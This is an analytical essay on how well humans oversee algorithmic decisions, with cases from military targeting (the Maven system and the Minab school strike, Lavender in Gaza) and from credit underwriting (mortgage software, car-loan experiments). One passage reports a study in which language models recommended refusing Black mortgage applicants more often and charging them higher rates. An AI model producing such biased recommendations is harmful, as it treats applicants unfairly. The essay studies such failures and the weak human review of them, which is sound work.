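Even capable reviewers may reasonably decline to check everything. Pilots in one of the studies behind *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected checking every recommendation. If they had to redo the whole task, the recommendation would save them no work. An organisation could require full checks only where an error would do the most harm, but then it should describe the remaining decisions as largely automated.

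Nearly all the experiments with AI vary the advice, the reviewer or the screen, but not which stage of the decision people hand over. To learn whether a bank loses more control by automating ranking or recommendation, a researcher would have to give loan officers the same software in several forms. One group might see the applications in order of risk, another might see a proposed answer for each, and a third might see a refusal that takes effect unless somebody stops it. The older automation research comes closest to this, but it studied people working with aircraft and control panels rather than deciding on loans. An experiment that starts with five résumés on a screen also can't measure what happened to people whom a filter had already removed.

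### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued, drawing on research of this kind, that most rely on oversight people can't reliably provide. He thinks such policies can do more harm than good because they make a flawed system look safe. An agency can then adopt software that it would otherwise have had to defend, and blame front-line staff when the software fails.

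Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can actually oversee it in the proposed way. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

His argument applies to much of the EU's AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of the Act's mention of automation bias. The awareness of this bias that the Act requires of overseers may do very little to reduce it. The professionals in Italy and Germany received an explicit warning about the generic AI, but its preferences still affected their choices. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into more practical questions, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and how the system records overrides. An employer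 could answer all of them and still not know whether its recruiters catch errors.

There is good evidence against the strongest version of Green's claim, that people can't oversee algorithms at all. The staff in Allegheny County partly compensated for a fault they didn't know about. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters on the Danish job site Jobindex made the software's recommendations more gender-balanced by choosing among them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports that judges often override algorithms and that some judges outperform them.

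The last finding probably supports Green's argument as much as it weakens it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 90 per cent did worse. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. All these judges had the same right to override, so a law that only grants that right would not have distinguished good overrides from bad ones.

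Green's demand for evidence is therefore still justified, even if his pessimism is too broad. An agency could mix old cases with known answers into a reviewer's work, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and remove all the old cases before anyone acts on her decisions. If she caught 10 of 50 errors, her *r* would probably be between 11 and 33 per cent. The agency would also need to count how many correct recommendations she overruled, or it might reward a reviewer who rejects everything.

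## Military targeting: where errors enter and who could have stopped them

No army publishes how often its officers catch mistakes in a target list. The evidence comes mostly from individual strikes that killed the wrong people, and from later accounts of those strikes by officials, journalists and researchers.

The most heavily reported case is the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike came on 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran. It destroyed the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using AI to help pick its targets, and many people suspected that AI had picked this one. To judge that suspicion, we need to know what the software does between a commander's request and a launch.

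### From a commander's request to a strike order

The US process has six phases, much like the NATO process that Ekelhof describes. The main software is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to recognise objects in drone footage. The system combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, lists the phases. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes most of what Maven can do in them.

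| Phase | What people do | What Maven can do | Stage of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander says what the strikes should achieve and sets limits | Little reported | Specification |
| 2. Target development | Analysts propose targets, check that they are military and put them in order | Detect objects in images and video, and suggest targets | Search, ranking, recommendation |
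| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match targets with weapons and estimate the harm to civilians | Suggest munitions and compare ways of hitting the target | Recommendation |
| 4. Commander's decision | The commander approves targets and assigns them to units | Present the options, with approval left to people | Approval |
| 5. Planning and execution | Units plan the attack and fire | Help staff plan it in the same program | Execution |
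| 6. Assessment | Analysts check what the strike hit | Little reported | Feedback into the next round |

How much the software contributes depends on the target. For a fixed site such as a naval base, Albergotti's sources describe a slow process. Analysts add the site to a list that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has built over decades. Military lawyers examine the list. A day or two before the strike, people recheck each target. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

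According to the same sources, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets in that campaign and helping to choose the weapons, so Maven seems to have had some part in the planned strikes too.

### The military case for these tools

Armies want this software mainly because it is fast. A rocket crew may be out of reach ten minutes after firing, and if analysts need an hour to find the launcher, it will probably fire again. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the US agency that runs Maven's image analysis, said 20 people using the software had outperformed the 2,000 who handled targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He had an interest in saying so,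 and the wars were very different, but the software plausibly saves a lot of labour.

The software might also protect civilians. Albergotti argues that AI can take in far more information than human analysts, and that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school in Minab. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

Accuracy is a weaker part of the case. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since then, and a tool that makes many mistakes can still be useful if people check its work.

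That takes time, though. Whitworth also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a team of 20 checked every one, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### What is known about Minab

The public evidence indicates that the United States carried out the attack, though President Trump has said, "I don't think it was us." Munitions experts matched fragments at the site to the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war, and a video shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

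The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 somebody fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. These changes were visible in commercial satellite images, and the school had a website.

Counts of the dead range from 156, the figure given by Minab's prosecutor, to 182. AP reports that Airwars, a London group that records civilian deaths, identified 157 people killed, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157. According to AP, Iranian state media reported 168 deaths in all, but Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore write in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers. The higher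 total may come from mistaking the number of dead for the number of dead children.

What happened inside the US military is much less certain, because nearly all the accounts come from anonymous officials. The officer leading the Pentagon's inquiry submitted a first version of the report in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that senior officials meant to withhold it until after the midterm elections. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it.

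### The old entry and the analyst's note

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. Central Command officers reportedly used that label to create the strike coordinates without checking it against recent images. Early accounts varied. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby. Most later reports agree that the information was out of date.

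Correcting the label would almost certainly have saved the school. Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have taken the building off the list if anyone had identified it there as a school.

An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. A US official similarly told AP that news of the discovery never spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

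The analyst searched well, but the targeting staff didn't see the result. Similarly, the engineer at the imaginary bank knew that the scores were unreliable for recent immigrants, but the head of lending did not. A link between the two systems could have prevented the strike, as could a rule that analysts must send such findings to whoever keeps the target list. It is hard to say how much the analyst is to blame without knowing whether they realised that the targeting staff couldn't see the note.

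The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places, which should catch errors like this. Wes Bryant, a former official, told AP that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. He said work to update it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. An updated list might have saved the school, but nobody has shown that the update would have reached Minab by February 2026.

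### Whether Maven chose the school

Reports of Maven's part in the strike appear to conflict. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. They described old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the site.

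Both accounts could be true. People could have left the wrong label in the database, and Maven could then have recommended the building because of it. The substitution test compares Maven with a human target developer using the same database. The human would probably have recommended the building too, since Central Command's officers reportedly trusted the label. If so, having Maven make the recommendation changed little for this building.

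It may have had an indirect effect. Just Security suggests that a system like Maven could have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer might well question a colleague's ten-year-old note but trust the same information on a screen that also displays live data. The worry is reasonable, though no evidence has emerged that this happened here.

The other possibility is that Maven affected the pace. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, although The New York Times says that Claude does not create targets directly and only helps identify points of interest. With a shorter list, planners might have left Minab for later or had time to check it. But a Guard naval base sixteen miles from the Strait of Hormuz would be an obvious early target in a war with Iran, so it could easily have been on a shorter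 list too.

Albergotti goes further than the former officials, writing that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. If Maven did recommend the site, that is too generous. Either the software had recent images and failed to detect the playground, or nobody had set it up to look. His claim that the military had software capable of spotting the change is more modest and better. The software only had to detect new walls and entrances, which is easier than recognising a school. Experts told him it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a check for such changes.

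### The warnings

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". According to Reed (2026) in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, they added the targets to the strike list anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Cohen repeats the account in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, but it still relies on unnamed sources.

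If CNN's sources are right, this was the last good chance to save the school. The evidence was in public images and on the internet, so an analyst who spent half an hour on the building would very probably have found it. Spending that long on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or just over three working days for a team of 20. The base was not going to move, and the United States had chosen when to start the war. Commanders could also have first struck the targets for which they had recent intelligence and held back the rest.

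The commanders had a correct warning in their own databases and overrode it, which is the opposite of automation bias. Training officers to distrust software might not prevent this kind of failure, because these officers apparently needed to take it more seriously.

### Approval and the missile

David Petraeus, a retired US general who was not involved in the operation, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Nothing reported so far suggests he is wrong. Whoever approved the strike presumably saw a file that described a military building. A military lawyer reading the same file would not have caught the error either because, as Just Security points out, a legal review that starts from an old classification won't reveal that it is wrong.

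The outcome would therefore probably have been the same if software, or a more conscientious officer with the same file, had handled this one approval. An officer who asked when anyone had last looked at the building might have stopped the strike, but only if she had the authority to hold back a target on the first day of a war. Her superiors had reportedly just decided not to wait for such checks.

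As far as anyone knows, the strike hit the target its operators chose. In Just Security's account, three missiles struck the compound. After the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second hit that room. AP has not been able to verify how many munitions hit the school, and it reports that teachers began phoning parents earlier, when they heard about the bombing of Tehran. Even at the execution stage, some of the children might have been saved if somebody had learned about them between impacts and been able to divert the later missiles. Probably nobody could have done so if the missiles were already minutes away.

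### After the strike

Assessment of the strike came too late to protect this school's pupils, but it could protect people near later targets. Within a week, the military had completed two standard stages of review, which indicated that the United States was responsible. A third stage, in which intelligence analysts go through all the available evidence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources say that Central Command also restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Another US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

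After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened. Nine months after Minab, officers who want to know whether their own target lists have the same fault must rely on news reports, unless they are among the few with access to the inquiry.

### The duty to verify a target

The law limits the commander's discretion. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take constant care to spare civilians. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats these rules as customary law, which binds the country anyway.

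Which precautions are feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions. A patrol under fire can't wait for new satellite images, but Central Command could have waited, so Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile the use of years-old data with the standard. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had adopted several of the relevant precautions in recent years, such as using more than one source of intelligence and having teams advise on nearby civilians.

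The duty covers both planners and approvers, so the targeting officers, their lawyers and the commander all share it. A commander who delegates the search for targets to Maven is still responsible for verifying them. If she knows the files are years old, reading each one carefully isn't enough to meet that responsibility.

Criminal liability is a separate question. The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum's *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) addressed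 whether the strike violated the laws of war. Their *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* addressed US accountability for it.

Much of the disagreement is about what the people involved knew. Just Security argued in March that a mistake caused by an old database falls well short of deliberately attacking civilians, and that even gross negligence probably isn't a war crime under the International Criminal Court's statute. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that this failure was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff at least accepted the risk.

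The warnings that CNN reported in July strengthen the Asser Institute's argument, though not decisively. They apparently described the intelligence as old but didn't mention that one of the buildings was a school. The commanders would then not have known that they were attacking a school, but because they had reason to doubt the intelligence and didn't check it, they would be more to blame than commanders who had every reason to trust it.

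Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it. The charge would fit someone the military had clearly assigned to update the entry or recheck the list.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In Minab, people had recorded the building long before Maven existed, but in an earlier case the software found the target. On the night in 2019 when US special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in the Syrian village of Barisha, they aimed most of their surveillance at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the AI detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack.

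Barakat, one of the three men in the vehicle, says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review, opened after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR.

By the substitution test, AI search was probably decisive here. People searching alone would have missed the vehicle, at least for a time, and the helicopters would have had no reason to attack it. Yet Maven made no obvious mistake, because there really was a vehicle. If Barakat is telling the truth, the error was somebody's judgment that the vehicle was a threat, which the commander at least accepted. So the stage that most affects the outcome may not be the stage where the error occurs.

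Better search does not necessarily protect civilians. Detecting more vehicles near a raid helps soldiers spot an ambush early, but it also gives a commander more strangers to make quick decisions about.

### Somalia and the missing records

A single case can't show whether Maven makes strikes more or less deadly for civilians overall. In an analysis for Airwars published in November 2026, Shabibi examined Somalia, where US special forces received Maven in December 2017. Shabibi found that harm to civilians increased afterward, and found no evidence that Maven reduced it.

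The military keeps secret how many of its strikes Maven assisted, so the comparison relies on the date the software arrived. Around that time, in March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of US strikes rose sharply that year. More strikes under looser rules could have killed more civilians even without AI. Maven's integration lead also told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, so the results might not apply elsewhere.

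For these reasons, the analysis is weak evidence that Maven caused additional deaths. It is more useful as a reply to the claim that AI has already made American strikes more precise, since anyone who makes that claim should be able to show a fall in civilian harm somewhere.

Researchers could trace errors much better if the military recorded which strikes used AI. In February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent his family a condolence letter. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of its use in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes.

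If that is true, the military can't compare its own error rates with and without Maven, or tell al-Rawi's family which people or systems selected the car he was standing near. This gap seems easy to close. Whitworth's agency already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products, and the military could carry that label through to the strike record and the inquiry into any deaths.

### Gospel and Lavender

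The best-known reports of reviewers merely approving a machine's choices come from Israel's war in Gaza in 2023 and 2024. Journalists reported that a system called the Gospel proposed targets, mainly buildings, while another, Lavender, identified people by their apparent links to Hamas, at one stage as many as 37,000. An Israeli intelligence source said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

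Reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which broke the story of Lavender, also reported that the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be mistakes. The magazine said reviewers mainly checked whether the target was a man, which would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male baker with the same name as a fighter.

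Israel's military denied much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its analysts had to examine each target independently. It acknowledged using the Gospel to recommend targets to analysts. The two sides may partly be describing different things, since a unit can ignore an army's rule requiring independent examination. The reports relied on anonymous intelligence officers, and no outside body has been able to inspect the systems or measure how often reviewers refused a target.

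If the sources were right, Lavender's use in Gaza is the clearest military example of a recommendation that was effectively the decision by the time an officer reviewed it. Even so, the officer's superiors had presumably set the pace of 20 seconds per name.

### Which stage the evidence implicates

In Minab, the evidence suggests that the failure was mainly in specification. The decisions that would most clearly have saved the school were about how old the data could be, whether an analyst's correction had to reach the target list, and whether the war could start before anyone had rechecked the targets. Target development also failed, since officers there could have looked at a recent photograph. Maven's recommendation probably mattered less than either, unless its speed was why nobody looked.

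Outdated information can cause the same kind of error without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. An army that stopped using Maven could still bomb a school because of an old database. Removing the old entries would have saved this school whether or not the army used Maven.

It would be rash to conclude from these strikes that human approval rarely saves anyone. A person apparently approved each strike and did not prevent the harm, but nobody investigates a strike that an officer refused after noticing a playground, so the public record consists almost entirely of approvers' failures. Judging how often approval saves people would require records of refusals, which armies have or could keep.

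The Pentagon's report could change this assessment of responsibility for Minab. If it shows that Maven displayed the old label without its date, the people who designed and accepted that screen would bear more of the responsibility. The commanders would bear less if the warnings never reached them, but if somebody told them there was a school on the compound, their approval would be the most serious failure in the chain.

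## Credit underwriting: scores, thresholds and loan officers

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most American mortgage lenders to tell regulators who applied for a loan, how much they wanted to borrow and what the lender decided, including refusals. Since 2018 lenders have also reported applicants' credit scores and what the underwriting software recommended, so researchers can compare the software's recommendations with lenders' decisions in millions of cases. Other researchers have run experiments that randomly assigned loans to a person or a program, which comes close to the substitution test.

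### From an offer to a refusal

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, describe how a typical mortgage application works. With the offer and the refusal notice added, the chain looks like this:

1. The lender chooses where to open branches, where to advertise and who gets an offer in the post.
2. A would-be borrower gets in touch. A loan officer or a website checks her credit score and asks about her income and savings. If the score is low, the officer may talk her out of applying.
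3. She applies, and the loan officer helps her gather payslips and bank statements. The officer doesn't make the final decision.
4. Software recommends whether to approve the loan. The most common program belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders. It weighs her credit history, her debts relative to her income, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and other factors. It may not use race or neighbourhood.
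5. An underwriter in a separate department checks the documents, applies any extra rules the lender has adopted, called *overlays*, and decides.
6. The lender sets the interest rate and fees.
7. If the lender refuses, it sends her a notice with the reasons.

Overlays are part of specification, even though an underwriter applies them at the approval stage. Pricing matters too, because approval at a rate the applicant can't afford is little better than a refusal. Khoei notes that some lenders automate a large share of their applications, while others still rely mainly on people.

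### The same scores with a different cut-off

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the lender somehow knows how many in each score band would repay.

| Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 580 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 580–619 | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| 620–659 | 150 | 138 | 12 |
| 660–699 | 200 | 192 | 8 |
| 700 and above | 450 | 445 | 5 |

With applicants' scores unchanged, the lender refuses 100 people at a cut-off of 580, 200 at 620 and 350 at 660. Of the 100 additional people refused at 620, 85 would have repaid, so the lender turns away nearly six good borrowers for each default it avoids. Raising the cut-off from 620 to 660 turns away more than eleven good borrowers for each additional default avoided.

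The best cut-off for the lender depends on facts that have nothing to do with the applicants. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $8,000, lending to the 580–619 band loses $35,000 and lending to the 620–659 band makes $42,000, so the cut-off should be 620. But if a default costs $15,000, perhaps because the lender is bad at recovering debts, lending to the 620–659 band loses $42,000 and the cut-off should be 660. The 150 people in that band would then be refused loans because of the lender's debt collection.

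A cut-off that applies to everyone can still affect groups differently. In the mortgage data, the average score was 726 for White applicants and 685 for Black applicants, so a higher cut-off will usually exclude a larger share of Black applicants than of White applicants.

### A different scoring model

If a lender always refuses the lowest-scoring 200 of its 1,000 applicants, a new scoring model can change who gets refused but not how many.

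In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther predicted defaults on US mortgages with traditional statistics and with machine learning, then modelled a market in which lenders used each method. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, and the interest rates that different groups paid moved further apart. Yet the gap in refusals shrank slightly, as Bhutta and colleagues note. In this modelled market, at least, the new scores changed what people paid more than who got a loan, so looking only at approvals would suggest that the better prediction method was mildly good for equality.

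The data behind a score may matter more than the method, because even a better algorithm can't do much with a credit file that is almost empty. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that credit scores predict default less precisely for disadvantaged groups, largely because their credit files contain less information. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would roughly halve the gap in approvals.

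Lenders can add rent payments to a sparse credit file. Fannie Mae's software didn't consider them in 2018 and 2019 but later did. This should help people who have always paid their rent and never had a credit card. But according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for characteristics that lenders aren't allowed to use.

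### Nine million mortgage applications

Bhutta and colleagues compared lenders' decisions with the software's recommendations on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the first three, which are rounded, so the calculated figures could be off by almost a percentage point.

| | All applicants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender refused | 10% | 8% | 18% |
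| Software did not recommend approval | 6% | 5% | 14% |
| Lender and software disagreed | 9% | 8% | 15% |
| Lender refused although the software recommended approval | about 6.5% | about 5.5% | about 9.5% |
| Lender approved although the software did not recommend it | about 2.5% | about 2.5% | about 5.5% |

These lenders used their own judgment rather than automatically following the software's recommendations. If the software had made the final decision, about 9 applicants in 100 would have received a different answer, and refusals would have fallen from 10 to 6 per cent.

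But the 9 per cent should not all be credited to human judgment. An underwriter may refuse a loan that the software passed because the applicant's income was lower than she had stated, or the house was worth less than expected. The underwriter may also be applying an overlay that leaves her no choice. In the other direction, she might approve a loan the software did not pass because she accepts the applicant's explanation for an old missed payment. The lender's staff had also seen the recommendation before deciding, so we can't tell from the figures what they would have done without it.

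If lenders had followed the software's recommendations, more Black and White applicants would have gotten loans, but the gap between the two groups would barely have narrowed. Lenders refused Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than White applicants, and the gap in the software's recommendations was about as large. After Bhutta and colleagues accounted for the recommendation, credit score, debts, income and other factors, the remaining gap with White applicants was 2 points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of Boston in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points.

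Discrimination may explain some of what remains, but Bhutta and colleagues think at least part of it reflects risks that their data don't cover, such as low cash savings.

NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises an earlier study of loans from 2009 to 2015. The study found that lenders who met borrowers in person rejected minority applicants about 6 per cent more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this line of research didn't account for applicants' credit scores. In their own data, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was about 2 points larger at online "fintech" lenders than elsewhere. The gap should have been smaller at online lenders if prejudiced loan officers were the main cause.

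The biggest differences were between lenders. Among White applicants with similar files and the same software recommendation, the refusal rate was about 13 percentage points higher at the strictest third of lenders than at the least strict third. For Black applicants the difference was about 18 points. The strict lenders' applicants looked no riskier, so the higher refusal rates most likely came from tougher rules. The unexplained racial gap was also larger at the strict lenders, at 3.8 points compared with 0.7.

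In a smaller set of 48 lenders, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers who paid late. Whether that justifies the extra refusals is debatable, since the government bears most of the loss when one of these mortgages fails. An applicant whom a strict lender turns down may only need to try another one, but the lender doesn't tell them which others would have approved the loan.

### Car loans assigned at random

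Comparisons between mortgage lenders are risky because applicants choose their lenders. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) avoids this problem with an experiment in car lending that randomly assigned each application to a person or an algorithm for underwriting. The 2020 version of the paper reports a sample of 140,000 applications.

The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit than loans underwritten by people, and their default rate was 6.8 per cent lower. If 100 of 1,000 loans underwritten by people had defaulted, about 93 of 1,000 underwritten by the algorithm would have. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complicated ones, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly steady.

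This is strong evidence that the lender gained from automating underwriting. It's less clear that borrowers did, because the algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates, so some of the extra profit probably came from them. The figures also cover only loans the lender made, so they don't show how many applicants the human underwriters and the algorithm each rejected.

Jansen and colleagues explain in a supplement that lenders gave their underwriters guidelines on how to value things like credit score and income, so the experiment did not compare free human judgment with a machine. The gap between people and the algorithm was widest around thresholds where an underwriter's interests could conflict with the lender's. For instance, an underwriter who wants to keep a car dealer happy gains most from being generous when an application falls just short of a cut-off. If underwriters did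 this, automation mainly helped the lender enforce its own rules.

### A slider for departing from the model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the opposite change, giving people more freedom to depart from a model. The 428 lenders in the study were companies that let business customers pay later for goods. The firm Credit2B scored those customers with a neural network and recommended a credit line for each. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, too many to know well.

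From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders could use an on-screen slider to raise or lower a recommended credit line. The others saw only the recommendation, though they could still depart from it within their employers' rules. Over the next three months, departures from the recommendation grew 18 per cent more among the lenders with the slider. These lenders moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total.

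On average, the later payments and credit scores of customers whose lenders had the slider improved relative to the other group's. But all of the improvement came from obscure private companies with neither published accounts nor social media pages. For other customers, extra discretion made no detectable difference. Where several suppliers were competing for a customer, lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more orders. They may have thought the orders justified the risk, but the model predicted only late payment, so its predictions didn't account for the benefit of winning orders.

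Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, and three months is a short time to judge loans. Still, the finding about obscure companies makes sense, since people can add most where they have information the model lacks. Similarly, the bail judges who outperformed an algorithm seemed to use information that wasn't available to it.

A Chinese lender's experience suggests the same. According to slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the company, in Zhejiang province, relied on people alone until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought back loan officers to make decisions with the AI's recommendations in front of them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more profit when a decision drew on "soft" information that is hard to quantify, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

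How an employer asks for review also matters. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. But disagreement alone isn't enough, since the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often disagreed with their AI and gained little from doing so.

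### Language models as underwriters

Most of these studies tested programs that turn a fixed list of facts into a number. A language model can also read an applicant's letter or bank statement, which might give it some of the soft information that loan officers have used.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang tested language models on real mortgage data, changing only the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants, and charging them higher interest rates. When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

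Those models are now old, and a bank would presumably not tell the software an applicant's race, though a letter might reveal it. The most relevant point here is how much difference one sentence of specification made. A lender could omit that sentence without anyone noticing, because no single refusal would look odd.

American bank regulators have given little guidance on this. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies replaced the existing guidance on managing model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. But the new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

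### People who never apply

None of the comparisons so far includes people who didn't apply. Bhutta and colleagues looked for some of them by comparing the number of mortgage applications with the number of credit checks by mortgage lenders. If many more people go through a credit check than apply, lenders may be discouraging some of them from applying.

People with low scores were much less likely to apply after a credit check, and this was about equally true of White and minority borrowers. At a given score, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than White borrowers to apply after a check, and Hispanic borrowers somewhat less. Bhutta and colleagues found no sign of large-scale discouragement by race. But their data on credit checks covered people who already had a mortgage, so they wouldn't include someone who has never owned a home and whom no lender has ever contacted.

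Regulators have recently loosened the rules on this stage. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, now prohibits less of the conduct that discourages people from applying. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, says the old version had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when marketing loans or opening branches. Rouzer was writing for an organisation involved in the lawsuit, but the point about who hears of a loan is fair.

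Borrowers, too, may soon delegate part of the search for credit. In a PYMNTS survey, 63 per cent of American adults said they would let an AI agent compare credit offers for them. If the agent leaves out the only lender that would have approved a borrower, neither the borrower nor the lender will find out.

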